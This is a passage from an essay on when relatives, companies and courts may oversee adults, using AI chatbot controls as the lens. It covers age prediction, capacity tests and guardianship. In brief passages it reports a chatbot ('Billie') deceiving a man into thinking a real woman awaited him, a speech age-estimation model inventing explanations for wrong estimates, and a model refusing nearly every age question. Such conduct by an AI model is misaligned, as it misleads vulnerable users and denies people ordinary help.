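Colin is well into his adult life. A limit on his evenings would interrupt that life and, unlike a limit on a child, wouldn't end when he reached a certain age. Franklin-Hall discusses this kind of case and rejects the idea that someone with the "mental age" of 13 should have the liberties of a 13-year-old. He says we should be very reluctant to treat adults with cognitive impairments paternalistically, and that when they can't live without assistance, we should design it so that they direct their own lives as much as possible.

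In Ruth's case, he considers whether old people have less to lose because they have already had the chance to make a life. He grants that late projects sometimes matter less to a person's sense of who she is. But some people reach the height of their careers after their peers have retired, and others use retirement to do what they always wanted to do. The end of a life can also carry special weight, like the last scene of a play, a comparison he takes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. And unlike limits on a teenager, which prepare the teenager for freedom, Ruth's loss of freedom at 80 doesn't prepare her for anything later.

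His argument applies only to adults with the minimal competence to make their own choices, and Ruth may lack it for some decisions. For those decisions, her stage of life doesn't determine what her son may do.

Adults also have more freedoms for an overseer to interfere with. ChatGPT's teen filter will block romantic role play for Hannah for another three years. Colin is free to have a sexual relationship with his girlfriend, but the same filter, if applied to him, would stop him from role-playing a romance. Hannah's parents can keep her away from a political channel before she is old enough to vote, whereas Daniel changed what a voter sees when he unsubscribed his 81-year-old mother from conspiracy channels. Hannah's parents will feed her even if she spends all her savings, and they gain nothing by stopping her. Ruth's son may inherit whatever she doesn't spend, which doesn't make him dishonest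 but does give him a conflict of interest that few parents of teenagers have. Disability advocates add that taking ordinary risks is part of being an equal, a claim known as dignity of risk.

One influential argument about children is based entirely on their future. In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that every child has a "right to an open future". *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) explains that Feinberg thought children hold some adult rights in trust until they are old enough to use them. A two-month-old can't walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate, in advance, her future right to do so. In the same way, parents who kept a daughter from learning to read would close off choices that belong to the adult she will become. The argument might let Hannah's parents stop her from publishing something under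 her real name that she could never take back. Under the same argument, they may not use their settings to keep her ignorant of other ways to live.

Millum argues that Feinberg's reasoning fails even for children. It would be wrong for Hannah's parents to choose her religion when she is 25, but that doesn't mean choosing it while she is a child violates her autonomy. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides at the time. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. In *No right to an open future*, Millum goes further and finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right to an open future. He argues that the sound claims people make in its name rest on children's interests and on other, uncontroversial rights.

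Even if Millum is wrong, the open-future argument doesn't support overseeing adults. Franklin-Hall quotes Feinberg's own view that when a mature adult has to choose between what he wants now and keeping his options open, we must respect his autonomy and not force the choice. Colin could learn to budget in the future, which is a good reason to offer him lessons. Ruth has fewer options to keep open, and her son can't justify a restriction by what she will be able to decide in five years.

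Feinberg also warned, in *Legal Paternalism* (1971), that adults treated as children will in time become like children, because people who never choose lose the power to judge and decide. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it is plausible for Colin, who would probably get worse at budgeting if his sister did it all. Ruth will eventually lose the skill because of her illness, whatever her son does, though perhaps not this year.

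### When a choice is not voluntary

Feinberg also offered a reason for stopping adults that does not depend on their resembling children. He rejected hard paternalism, which would protect competent adults against their will even from fully voluntary choices, but accepted soft paternalism, which allows interference when a harmful choice is not voluntary enough. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a choice can fall short because of coercion, a mistake about an important fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning, or a lack of careful thought. Franklin-Hall reports that Feinberg reduced the grounds for interference to two, that the person either couldn't help it or didn't really know what he was doing. The first covers powerful compulsions, such as severe mental illness, but not everyday weakness of will.

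The larger and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to leave it alone. Feinberg also allowed temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary, as Arneson notes in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980).

The standard example comes from Mill. A man is about to cross a bridge that has been found unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may seize him and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the bystander should only warn him, unless he is "a child, or delirious", or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. These exceptions cover children and also adults in temporary states of mind that anyone can experience.

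Hannah, Colin and Ruth each want to send $400. If the person asking for it doesn't exist, all three are mistaken about an important fact, and a law professor who believed the same story would be too. A bank can treat all four the same way by holding the payment for an hour and explaining why.

After the hour, what is allowed depends on who is sending the money. Hannah's parents can still refuse. Colin can send it if he understands that this is probably a fraud and wants to take the chance. If he were sending his life savings, Feinberg's standard would be higher, and casually accepting the risk would not meet it. Ruth may be unable to remember the explanation long enough to use it. In that case her choice remains involuntary, and soft paternalism permits her son to stop this payment, but not to read her chats or decide whether she pays the window cleaner tomorrow.

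On Feinberg's view, Wongbandue's mistaken belief that a real woman was waiting for him in New York could have justified delaying him, even if his stroke had not affected his capacity. A delay might not have changed his mind.

Soft paternalism requires a reason for overriding each choice, whereas parental controls apply to an account all the time. Feinberg could defend this broader control over children because their limitations affect nearly everything they do and only growing up removes them. The limitations of advanced dementia also affect nearly everything a person does, and no treatment removes them. The comparison with a small child comes closest to holding here, although a person with dementia will not outgrow these limitations. Ruth has not reached that stage, and Colin's disability is not of that kind.

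Ruth's son also cannot justify overseeing her on the grounds that she might thank him later. Arneson illustrates Feinberg's position with young adults who take up smoking because it suits their image, knowing that older people tend to regret it. In Feinberg's view, the choice is still theirs. Ruth's wishes from before her illness are a separate question, because they can conflict with what she wants now.

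Arneson thinks soft paternalism greatly exaggerates the difference between a choice that is barely voluntary enough and one that just misses. He also notes that a person can make a rash and self-destructive choice and still feel strongly that it is his own. Ruth may be furious when the bank stops her payment. Telling her that she didn't really choose to make it is unlikely to calm her down, and the insult is a harm even when the bank is right.

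### The case for protecting adults anyway

Someone who favours transfer could accept most of these distinctions and still object that they do little to protect Ruth. A fraudster can take her money as easily as Hannah's, and she has no working life ahead in which to earn it back. If her son respects her independence until she loses the house, many people would call that neglect. Mill's opponent made the same objection when he asked whether society should "abandon to their own guidance those who are manifestly unfit for it".

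Arneson gives this complaint its best philosophical support. He argues that any right protects some things that matter a great deal and others that hardly matter. A seat belt law and a religious government that dictates almost every choice in people's lives both interfere with people for their own good, but the government's interference is vastly more serious. He calls it "fanaticism" to refuse absolutely to interfere when the intrusion is slight and the harm it would prevent is enormous. He adds that people differ widely in how well they choose, often because of genes and upbringing they aren't responsible for. A strict rule against interference does very little harm to people who choose well, but Ruth could lose her home because of it.

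Arneson argues persuasively that leaving people alone is not always respectful. But his argument favours mild interference where the stakes are high, and it would apply to people of any age and ability. Holding an unusually large payment for an hour is a mild interference, much like requiring a seat belt. A son reading every conversation his mother has until she dies is far more intrusive, and the money at risk doesn't justify that if the hold would have saved it. The neglect argument therefore gives Ruth a strong claim to protection, but it doesn't show that she should get the same settings as a 15-year-old.

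Schroeder's own theory could justify paternalism by relatives on different grounds. He argues that paternalism is permitted by a certain kind of relationship, not by the status of the person on the receiving end. The relationship must be committed and forward-looking, and one person must have real influence on who the other becomes. A father who makes his daughter keep practising is betting that she will come to regard the effort as her own. Schroeder accepts that siblings, spouses and very close friends can have such relationships, so Colin's sister may have some licence to push him in areas where she has real influence.

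Ruth's son is also committed to her, but his bet is much worse because she has less future for his influence to shape, and her dementia may prevent her from ever coming to see his decisions as her own. A chatbot company has no such commitment to any of its users, so on Schroeder's theory it would need some other justification for a curfew, even for Hannah.

Other people cause much of the harm in these cases, and preventing that harm is not paternalism. Mill thought society should not protect a competent adult from himself, but could hold people responsible for failing to protect the defenceless against ill-usage. Stopping a man from defrauding Ruth doesn't require judging her mental capacity. Mill was less certain about people who make a living by encouraging others to do what may harm them, such as the keeper of a gambling house. He gave arguments on both sides, including that such people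 can't give impartial advice. A company that profits from the time people spend with its chatbot has a similar interest when the chatbot flirts with a confused man.

Rules for the fraudster and the company don't restrict Hannah, Colin or Ruth. But they won't always be enough. If the fraudster is abroad and impossible to identify, the payment can only be stopped at Ruth's account. Her son can make a good case for a one-hour hold there without comparing her to a child.

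## Deciding which adults are covered

A bank can hold every unusually large payment for an hour without deciding which of its customers are vulnerable. But if a control stays on one person's account, somebody has to decide whose account gets it. A wrong decision either leaves a vulnerable person unprotected or restricts someone who didn't need protection.

Companies that make teen products set an age line and estimate which side of it each user is on. Courts use a capacity test, in which an assessor checks whether a person is able to make a particular decision. Software can also search what people write or say for signs of impairment. Researchers have worked on this for years, mostly to help doctors.

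### An age line enforced by prediction

Since January 2026, OpenAI has used age prediction, as well as the birthday a user enters, to decide who gets ChatGPT's teen protections. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals the model combines: the stated age, how long the account has existed, the hours when someone is usually active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can override a stated date of birth. It can also change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may move into ChatGPT for Teens.

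When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it applies the teen protections. This makes sense for a company worried about children, since temporarily losing violent role play harms an adult less than having access to it harms a 13-year-old. The policy also restricts adults whose habits resemble a teenager's.

An adult whose account moves this way keeps the account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An outside company, Persona, then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so it should not make the same mistake again.

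This works reasonably well for a confident user who has a passport available. It is harder for someone with dementia, who has to notice the email, believe it and photograph a document. An unexpected message asking for a passport also resembles the scams that families tell older relatives to ignore. A helper can assist but may not be able to complete the process for them, since OpenAI does not let parents or guardians verify a teenager's age on the teenager's behalf, and its help pages describe no separate route for an adult's guardian. Some adults without any impairment dislike the procedure too. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, many adults wrongly placed in teen mode objected less to the extra click than to giving more personal details to correct the company's error.

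### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI's two explanations of the system give no error rates. The best-known figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people.

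OpenAI has not said in either explanation what share of adults it misclassifies as minors, which is the figure that matters for adults. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If about 900 million of them are adults, each percentage point misclassified would put 9 million adults in teen mode.

Outside testing suggests that the system may seldom move accounts. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. This is hard to reconcile with the complaints from adults unless the system relies heavily on long-term habits, which a test account a few days old has had little time to show. An adult who has asked homework questions late at night for two years would have a much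 longer record of them.

Researchers have measured how often a different system, which reads only the conversation, mistakes adults for minors. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 1,665 synthetic Chinese dialogues in which no speaker stated an age. Half were written as if by minors. A language model simply asked to judge whether the speaker was a minor identified 88% of the minors, and the published figures imply that it also flagged about 18% of the adults. The full system, which had to tie each conclusion to something the speaker had said about themselves, identified 90% of the minors and flagged about 6% of the adults.

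Those adults were deliberately hard cases, such as university students and people sitting professional exams, so an ordinary group of adults might produce fewer false alarms, but adults with an intellectual disability might produce more. The system treats stable adult responsibilities as strong evidence of adulthood, and the adult examples involved work, renting and university study. A woman of 30 who lives with her parents, attends a day centre and has a set bedtime would show little of that evidence.

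People are not reliably better at this. Fifty adults read 40 of the dialogues, a selection weighted toward difficult ones, and judged 72.6% of them correctly on average. On borderline cases they were right 54.8% of the time, little better than guessing. Unlike OpenAI's software, Zhang and colleagues' does not class the speaker as a minor when the evidence is insufficient. The researchers warn against triggering serious automated actions from its output alone, and recommend human review and a way to appeal.

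Even a good model can fail once a company builds it into a product. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to estimate age from recordings of children under 13. The models wrongly estimated that the children were over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. One model classed children aged 5 to 10 as people in their thirties and forties because a software library had silently corrupted the recordings, and it made up explanations for these estimates. A provider replaced another model with a successor that refused nearly every question about age. Measuring error rates in a laboratory would not have revealed either fault, so companies need to test the product as people use it.

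### When a selfie makes the error worse

Persona's selfie check is meant to help adults who are wrongly predicted to be minors. It works only if software can estimate their age from their faces, which is difficult even for people without a disability. In a 2026 briefing, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, puts the average error of the best facial systems at around 2.5 years for people near the 16-to-18 boundary. Services allow for this error with a "challenge age". For example, a site for over-18s may ask anyone who looks under 25 for further proof.

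For some disabled adults, the error is much larger. Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, ran two commercial tools, Clarifai and Amazon's Rekognition, on photographs of people with and without Down syndrome. Their tables allow a direct comparison for people aged 20 to 59:

| | Clarifai: placed in an age range under 20 | Rekognition: placed in an age range under 20 |
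|---|---|---|
| Adults with Down syndrome | 22 of 88 (25%) | 18 of 88 (20%) |
| Adults without it | 2 of 107 (2%) | 4 of 104 (4%) |

Some of this gap reflects age, since the group with Down syndrome contained more people in their twenties, who are easier to mistake for teenagers. But among people in their twenties, Clarifai still placed a third of those with Down syndrome under 20, against 2 of 25 in the comparison group. Many of the photographs came from web searches, and the study did not test Persona. The under-20 ranges include 18- and 19-year-olds. The study therefore doesn't show how many adults with Down syndrome would fail ChatGPT's check, but its results are a good reason to test this.

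Tests in Eticas Foundation's *The Impact of Facial Recognition on People with Disabilities* found errors in both directions. One tool, DeepFace, estimated the ages of people with Down syndrome at anywhere from 16 years too low to 23 years too high, or the reverse, depending on how the foundation calculated the difference. A challenge age of 25 doesn't leave enough margin for errors that large. These two studies are small and cover mainly one condition, but they do measure the disability gap, so the disability newsletter essay *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* goes too far in arguing that nobody has. POST notes that Britain's Equality Act 2010 may apply if the technology works less well for certain groups.

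The help page offers government ID as the fallback for people who can't take a selfie. An ID solves the problem for people who have one, but an adult who has never driven or travelled abroad may not have one.

Even if OpenAI fixed all of this and classified every user's age perfectly, the age cutoff would never cover Colin or Ruth, and a second cutoff for older people would still miss Colin. An adult with a disability whom the software mistakes for a teenager may benefit from the filter, but only for as long as the mistake lasts.

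### The capacity test, step by step

Suppose Ruth's son wants to block her companion chatbot because she tells it about her savings. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an assessor has to ask whether she can currently make her own decision about using this chatbot.

People must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't. That might mean explaining the chatbot in short sentences, showing her an example on the screen, or visiting in the morning if she is clearer then. The explanation also has to be correct, so an assessor would have had to tell Wongbandue the truth about his chatbot before testing him.

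After that help, Ruth is unable to make the decision if she cannot do any one of these things:

- Understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of using the chatbot or giving it up. She needs the main points and not the technology.
- Retain the information long enough to decide. Forgetting it by the evening is not enough to fail her.
- Use or weigh it. If she can repeat that the chatbot is a program but goes on to lay a place for it at dinner, she may understand the words without being able to use them.
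- Communicate her decision, by speech, a gesture or any other means.

If she fails at one of them, the assessor still has to show that an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain is the reason. The impairment or disturbance may be permanent, like dementia, or temporary, like delirium. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court said the assessor should first ask whether the person can make the decision, and only then whether an impairment explains why not. Starting with the diagnosis would make it too easy to assume that she lacks capacity. The assessor can conclude that she lacks it only if that is more likely than not.

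If Ruth understands that the chatbot is software and that its maker stores what she types, and says she enjoys the company anyway, the decision to use it is hers, even if her son may think it unwise. Chambers' *Re W a case about capacity autonomy and support* describes a 2025 case in which the Court of Protection, which hears mental capacity cases in England and Wales, found that a 32-year-old woman with a learning disability could decide about sexual relationships and marriage. The judge accepted that she was still vulnerable and would need support.

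### What a person must understand about the internet

In two linked cases in February 2019, the Court of Protection judge Mr Justice Cobb worked out how the test applies to going online. Mr A, a young man with a learning disability, had sent intimate images of himself to strangers. Miss B was in her thirties and had a learning disability and epilepsy. UK Human Rights Blog's *Mental capacity for social media and the internet* (2019) describes her as spending much of her time at home watching television and becoming aggressive when people challenged her. A man known as Mr C messaged her continually on WhatsApp.

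Cobb first decided that using the internet and social media is a separate decision from whom to meet or what care to accept. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, social media and the internet* reports his reason: folding it into those broader questions could take away freedom in an area that matters a great deal to disabled people. He then listed what a person has to be able to understand, retain, and use or weigh:

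1. Other people can pass on what you share, including to strangers, without your knowing or being able to stop them.
2. Some sites have privacy and location settings that limit this.
3. Rude or offensive material that you post or share can upset people.
4. Strangers you meet online may lie about who they are, and an online "friend" may not be friendly.
5. Some of them may want to exploit or harm you, including sexually or financially.
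6. Looking at or sharing extremely offensive material may be a crime and get you into trouble with the police.

He kept the standard modest. For the second point, a person has to know that the settings exist and be able to decide, with support, whether to use them, but does not need to know how they work. He chose the words "rude or offensive" because people with learning disabilities would understand them to include sexual material.

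Cobb left out the risk that the internet can be addictive or psychologically harmful. He reasoned that many people with capacity never think about that risk or don't care about it, so it would be unfair to require a disabled person to. So even if Ruth's son thinks her attachment to a companion chatbot is unhealthy, and he may be right, the fact that she doesn't see the risk is weak evidence of incapacity, because millions of other adults don't see it either.

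Mr A and Miss B both failed the test. Cobb made a final declaration about Mr A and, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Re A (Capacity)*, approved the local authority's plan for his internet access and safety. His declaration about Miss B was only interim, because people still had to try practicable ways of helping her gain capacity. He also considered whether the real problem was pressure from her father and Mr C. He found that both influenced her, but that her impairment more clearly explained why she couldn't decide, a finding he needed to establish the causal link to an impairment.

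The results of deciding each question separately bothered Cobb himself. He found that Miss B had capacity to choose where to live, even with someone who plainly wouldn't look after her, but not to choose her care. In June 2019, the Court of Appeal upheld the interim declaration on social media but overturned the finding on residence, because it conflicted with the finding that she couldn't decide about her care. The court also treated lists of relevant information as guidance, which judges should adapt to the facts of each case.

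The courts will need that flexibility for chatbots. Cobb wrote his list when the danger online was other people, and no court appears to have written an equivalent one for conversations with software. His fourth point comes closest, but it concerns people who lie about who they are, and "Billie" was not a person. A list for chatbots might start with the fact that the user is not talking to a person, even if the replies claim otherwise. It would also cover confident mistakes about medicine or money, and the fact that a company receives what the user types. Mr A might understand everything on that list and still lack capacity to use social media, or have capacity for social media but not for chatbots, so an overseer should not assume that a court's finding about one covers the other.

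### What it takes to apply the test

Later cases show that judges want substantial evidence before they restrict someone. In *Re AA* (2021), a psychiatrist who had long been involved concluded that a young man lacked capacity to decide about the internet and social media, and the local authority urged the judge to agree. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection judge reaches different conclusion to psychiatrist on capacity*, the judge found the evidence insufficient and refused to approve daily checks of his devices.

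*Presumption of capacity*, by Karim and Hurst, reports that in the 2025 case *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council*, the court gave limited weight to expert evidence based only on documents. The court also held that refusing an assessment, or behaving in a challenging way, does not show incapacity. A chatbot that infers a user's capacity from their messages is also making an assessment from text alone, with no expert involved. If the user refuses to answer its questions, that does not show incapacity either.

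The process can also be slow. In a 2023 ruling, the judge Katie Gollop dealt with an application made in August 2021 about a profoundly deaf man in his fifties. The parties did not agree that he lacked capacity to decide about his home, care and internet use until the end of a day-and-a-half hearing. She was asked for a written judgment partly because professionals seemed to differ over how to diagnose a learning disability.

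Most decisions never reach a judge. The Act lets carers act in someone's best interests if they have taken reasonable steps to establish that the person lacks capacity and reasonably believe it. But a company with a billion users has no carer present to assess each one. It could accept someone else's finding, though it would have to check which decisions the finding covers. Even an appointed decision-maker may not have authority over a person's internet use. Solicitors Journal's *XY, Re* reports that a standard welfare order for a 29-year-old man did not cover it.

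### How far doctors agree

The capacity test would be an unreliable way to decide who is covered if its result depended on who did the assessing. *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson and colleagues, 1997) is the best-known evidence that it can. Five doctors experienced in assessing capacity watched videotaped interviews with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people, and judged whether each person could consent to medical treatment.

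The doctors agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people but only 56% of the time about those with Alzheimer's. For the people with Alzheimer's, kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.14. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The doctors had watched the same recordings, so changes in the patients from day to day can't explain their disagreement. They must have applied different standards or weighed the same answers differently.

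Better methods improve agreement between assessors. When Marson's team repeated the exercise in 2000 and gave doctors specific legal standards to apply, the doctors agreed more often. In *Reliability of Mental Capacity Assessments in Psychiatric In-patients* (2005), Ruth Cairns and colleagues had two interviewers see patients one to seven days apart, using a structured interview to guide a yes-or-no judgement. Their agreement was very good, with a kappa of 0.82. Some of the patients on those wards were probably much easier to judge than people with mild dementia, so the structured interview may explain only part of that agreement.

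A careful assessor with a structured interview and a clear question can be fairly reliable, but an untrained relative worried about an inheritance probably won't be. Even doctors have disagreed most when assessing people with mild dementia, the stage at which families are likely to start arguing about phones and chatbots.

### Detecting impairment from language

Software could avoid some of this trouble by looking for impairment in everyone's language automatically. Alzheimer's disease can affect how people speak and write well before it affects everything else. They may pause more, lose nouns and use vaguer words. Several research teams have trained computers to find such signs:

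| Study | People and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (2020), using a benchmark by Luz and colleagues | 156 people, half with Alzheimer's, described a picture aloud; 48 kept for testing | 89.6% correct |
| Eyigoz and colleagues (2020) | 80 people in the test group described a picture in writing while cognitively normal; half later developed Alzheimer's | 70% correct |
| Amini and colleagues (2024) | 166 people with mild cognitive impairment took a recorded interview | 78.5% correct in predicting who would develop Alzheimer's within six years |

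These results are impressive, especially those of Eyigoz and colleagues, whose participants wrote their descriptions an average of more than seven years before diagnosis. Newer language models may well do better on the same material. But 89.6% is 43 of 48 people, and two more mistakes would have lowered it to about 85%.

The tasks were also much more uniform than chatbot conversations. Everyone described the same picture or answered an examiner's questions, so a missing word was easy to notice. A message to a chatbot might be a pasted letter, a dictated shopping list or three words that autocorrect has changed. Someone writing in a second language may use simple words and odd grammar. A stroke can damage a person's language while leaving their judgement largely intact, and Colin, who doesn't have dementia, finds long messages hard to read.

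The software also has to work out whom the evidence is about. Zhang and colleagues built their age detector to ignore remarks about other people and memories of the speaker's own school days. A dementia detector would need to make similar distinctions, because a daughter who asks ten questions a week about forgotten pills and missing keys may be describing her mother. Zhang's team also trained their system to decide when to look for a minor, since one mention of school or family doesn't justify profiling someone. A company that scanned every conversation for dementia would be making medical guesses even about people with ordinary requests, such as for a recipe.

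### What a flag would mean

Even a detector that performs well can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few users have the condition it detects. Suppose 1% of a million users have a cognitive impairment, and the detector flags 90% of the people who have one (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 95% of the people who don't (its specificity). It would then flag 9,000 people with an impairment and 49,500 without one.

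The detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 impaired users and misses the other 1,000. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 unimpaired users, or 49,500 people. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 people flagged have an impairment, so about 15% of the flags are right.

The share depends mostly on how common impairment is among the people it checks:

| Among 1,000,000 users | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
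|---|---|---|---|
| 1% impaired, specificity 95% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% impaired, specificity 99% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 10% impaired, specificity 95% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 50% impaired, specificity 95% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

The last row resembles a research sample in which half the people have Alzheimer's, and it shows why a detector can do well in a study but badly in a product. The third row is closer to the US population aged 65 and over, about 10% of whom have dementia, according to a 2022 estimate by Manly and colleagues. A company could therefore get better results by checking only older users, but it would again be singling people out by age, and a third of its flags would still be wrong. GrandGuard treats age as one cue among several, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

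Repeated checks produce more false flags. If the software ran every month and each month's errors were independent, about 46% of unimpaired users would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. The real share would be lower because the errors would not be independent. The detector would repeatedly flag the same unusual writers, such as people with dyslexia, a stutter or imperfect English.

Even when a flag is correct, most of the capacity test remains to be done. The software hasn't identified what Ruth is deciding, explained the relevant facts or given her any help. It can't assess whether she can remember those facts long enough to use them. If she makes a bad choice, it can't show that her dementia caused it, because people without dementia also send money to strangers. Suppose half of the 9,000 correctly flagged users were unable to make a particular decision, which is probably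 an overestimate because the detector picks up mild impairment. Then fewer than 8% of all flagged users would lack capacity for that decision.

How far a company may reasonably act on such a flag depends on how the action affects the other 92%. If the chatbot repeats an amount of money in plain words and asks Ruth whether she meant to send it, someone treated the same way by mistake loses a few seconds. If it locks her account or writes to her son, someone flagged by mistake loses some privacy or freedom because of how they phrase a sentence. The same applies to the age line. A filter applied to an adult by mistake is a nuisance they can undo with an ID, but an overseer appointed by mistake would be much worse. Restricting an adult against their will requires somebody to take the time to ask what that person understands about the decision they face.

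## Who may oversee an adult: guardians and supporters

Suppose an assessor finds that Ruth, the retired bookkeeper with moderate dementia, can't decide for herself whether to keep using her companion chatbot. Her son still needs a legal basis for deciding in her place before he can take charge of her account.

Hannah's parents have had legal authority over her since she was born, without having to apply for it. It covers her phone as well as her bedtime, and it ends when she turns 18, as ChatGPT's parental controls do. From then on, no parent, spouse, adult child or care worker has general authority over her just because they are close to her. There are narrow exceptions. Many American states let a close relative consent to medical treatment for a patient who can't, and English law protects carers who reasonably act in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity. Neither rule entitles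 a relative to make a company give them access to the person's account.

### Authority from the adult: powers of attorney

In a power of attorney, a person who has capacity authorises someone else, her attorney, to act for her. The attorney ("agent" in most American statutes) doesn't have to be a lawyer. The authority can cover one bank account or all her finances, and she can sign a separate document for health care. A durable power stays in force after she loses capacity, which is why most people sign one. She can make one without a judge and revoke it for as long as she understands what she is doing.

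An attorney's authority usually runs alongside that of the person who granted it. If Ruth signed a financial power of attorney naming her son, both of them can pay her electricity bill, and he can ask her bank about a strange payment. He can't use the document to forbid her to send $400 if she is able to make that decision. Parental controls, by contrast, let a parent block what a child does. An attorney needs a separate login much more than a way to restrict the account holder's.

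Powers of attorney are cheap and private, but the privacy means that usually no court reviews what the attorney does unless somebody complains, and by then the money may be gone.

### Authority from a court: full and limited guardianship

If an adult has signed nothing and can no longer do so, her family may have to go to court. Each American state has its own guardianship law. The current model law is the Uniform Law Commission's *Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2017). Washington and Kansas have adopted versions of it. The Kansas version takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Kansas Legislature's *Supplemental Note on House Bill No. 2359* (2025). The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) includes the model text, its official comments and the changes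 proposed for Kansas.

Under the model act, a guardian makes personal decisions, such as where the adult lives, and a conservator manages her property. California uses "conservator" for both. A court may appoint a guardian only on clear and convincing evidence, which is a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" of English capacity law. The evidence has to establish that:

- the adult can't meet essential requirements for her physical health, safety or self-care;
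- the reason is that she can't take in and evaluate information, or can't make or communicate decisions, even with support services, technology or help from a supporter;
- nothing milder than guardianship would meet her needs.

The last condition is the rule of the least restrictive alternative. The second condition mentions technology, which may matter a good deal for AI. If a chatbot reads Colin his letters and reminds him which bills he has paid, his sister can't get a guardianship by arguing that he would be lost without one. A company that blocked Colin from using the chatbot because he is vulnerable could take away a support that keeps him out of guardianship.

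A full guardian gets every power that state law allows, while a limited guardian gets only the powers the court lists. The court may not order a full guardianship where a limited one would be enough. According to the official comment, most guardianships should be limited, because almost everyone can still do or decide something. A judge can also authorise a single transaction, such as the sale of a house, without appointing a guardian. If Ruth's trouble is large payments to strangers, an order about large payments would fit better than one covering her whole life.

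Ruth's son would face a demanding procedure that a parent doesn't go through to set quiet hours for a teenager. He would have to list the milder options he had considered, explain why they weren't enough, and name anyone whose contact with her he wanted to limit. Someone would have to hand Ruth the papers in person, and with narrow exceptions the hearing couldn't go ahead unless she took part, by video if necessary. The Kansas draft also gives her a lawyer.

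A guardian has to make the decision he reasonably believes the adult would make if she could, based on her past and present wishes. He may decide based on her best interest only if he can't work out what she would choose, or if her choice would unreasonably harm her. The drafters feared that a general duty to act in the adult's best interest would lead guardians to pick whatever was safest. If Ruth has always hated a silent house, her guardian has to start by assuming she would probably want the chatbot, even if he finds it distasteful.

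Unlike a parent, he must also file a plan for her care within 60 days and tell the court immediately if she becomes able to exercise a right it had removed.

### Cutting off contact

The model act comes closest to regulating parental controls where it limits a guardian's power over contact. A guardian may not restrict an adult's visits, phone calls, post or electronic communications, including social media, without a specific court order or an existing protective order. According to the comment, an order granting "all powers available under state law" isn't specific enough.

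A guardian acting alone may restrict an adult's contact with a particular person if that person poses a risk of significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The restriction can last up to seven business days if the person is a relative or someone the adult already knew socially, and up to 60 days otherwise.

Linda Wongbandue hid her husband's phone on the day he set out. If a court had made her his guardian under this act, she could have blocked a dangerous stranger for up to 60 days. Hiding the phone also cut him off from his friends in Thailand, and as a guardian she would have needed a court's permission for that. The rule would have given her a reason to block only one Messenger account instead.

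But "Billie" wasn't a person, and courts don't seem to have decided whether contact with a chatbot counts as interaction with "others". If it doesn't, a guardian could switch off a companion chatbot indefinitely, subject only to his general duty to decide as the adult would. The official comment gives the adult, not the would-be visitor, the right to contact, and Ruth might miss the chatbot as much as she would miss a neighbour. Blocking it isn't obviously wrong, since software has no right to visit anyone, but a cautious company would ask for explicit authority before it let a guardian do so for months.

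Washington also makes guardians tell adults about these rights. The Revised Code of Washington's *Notice of order of appointment* (2023) requires them to give the adult a plain-language statement within 30 days, in at least 16-point type. The statement must mention social media and explain how to complain. An AI company could put a similar notice inside the account, where Ruth would see it again after she lost the paper.

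States differ on what happens when a guardian and the holder of a power of attorney disagree. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Special limitations on guardian's power* (2022), a guardian can't revoke a power of attorney, and the holder's health-care decisions prevail unless a court orders otherwise. The Kansas committee deleted the equivalent rule and kept a state law that lets guardians revoke powers of attorney. So if Ruth's son holds her power of attorney and a court makes her nephew her guardian, a company can't tell whose instructions to follow without checking state law and the court order.

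### Reading the account

A guardian's power to limit contact is separate from access to an account. Most states have adopted some form of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), which covers account access by fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone legally required to act for another person's benefit, such as a guardian, an attorney or the executor of a will.

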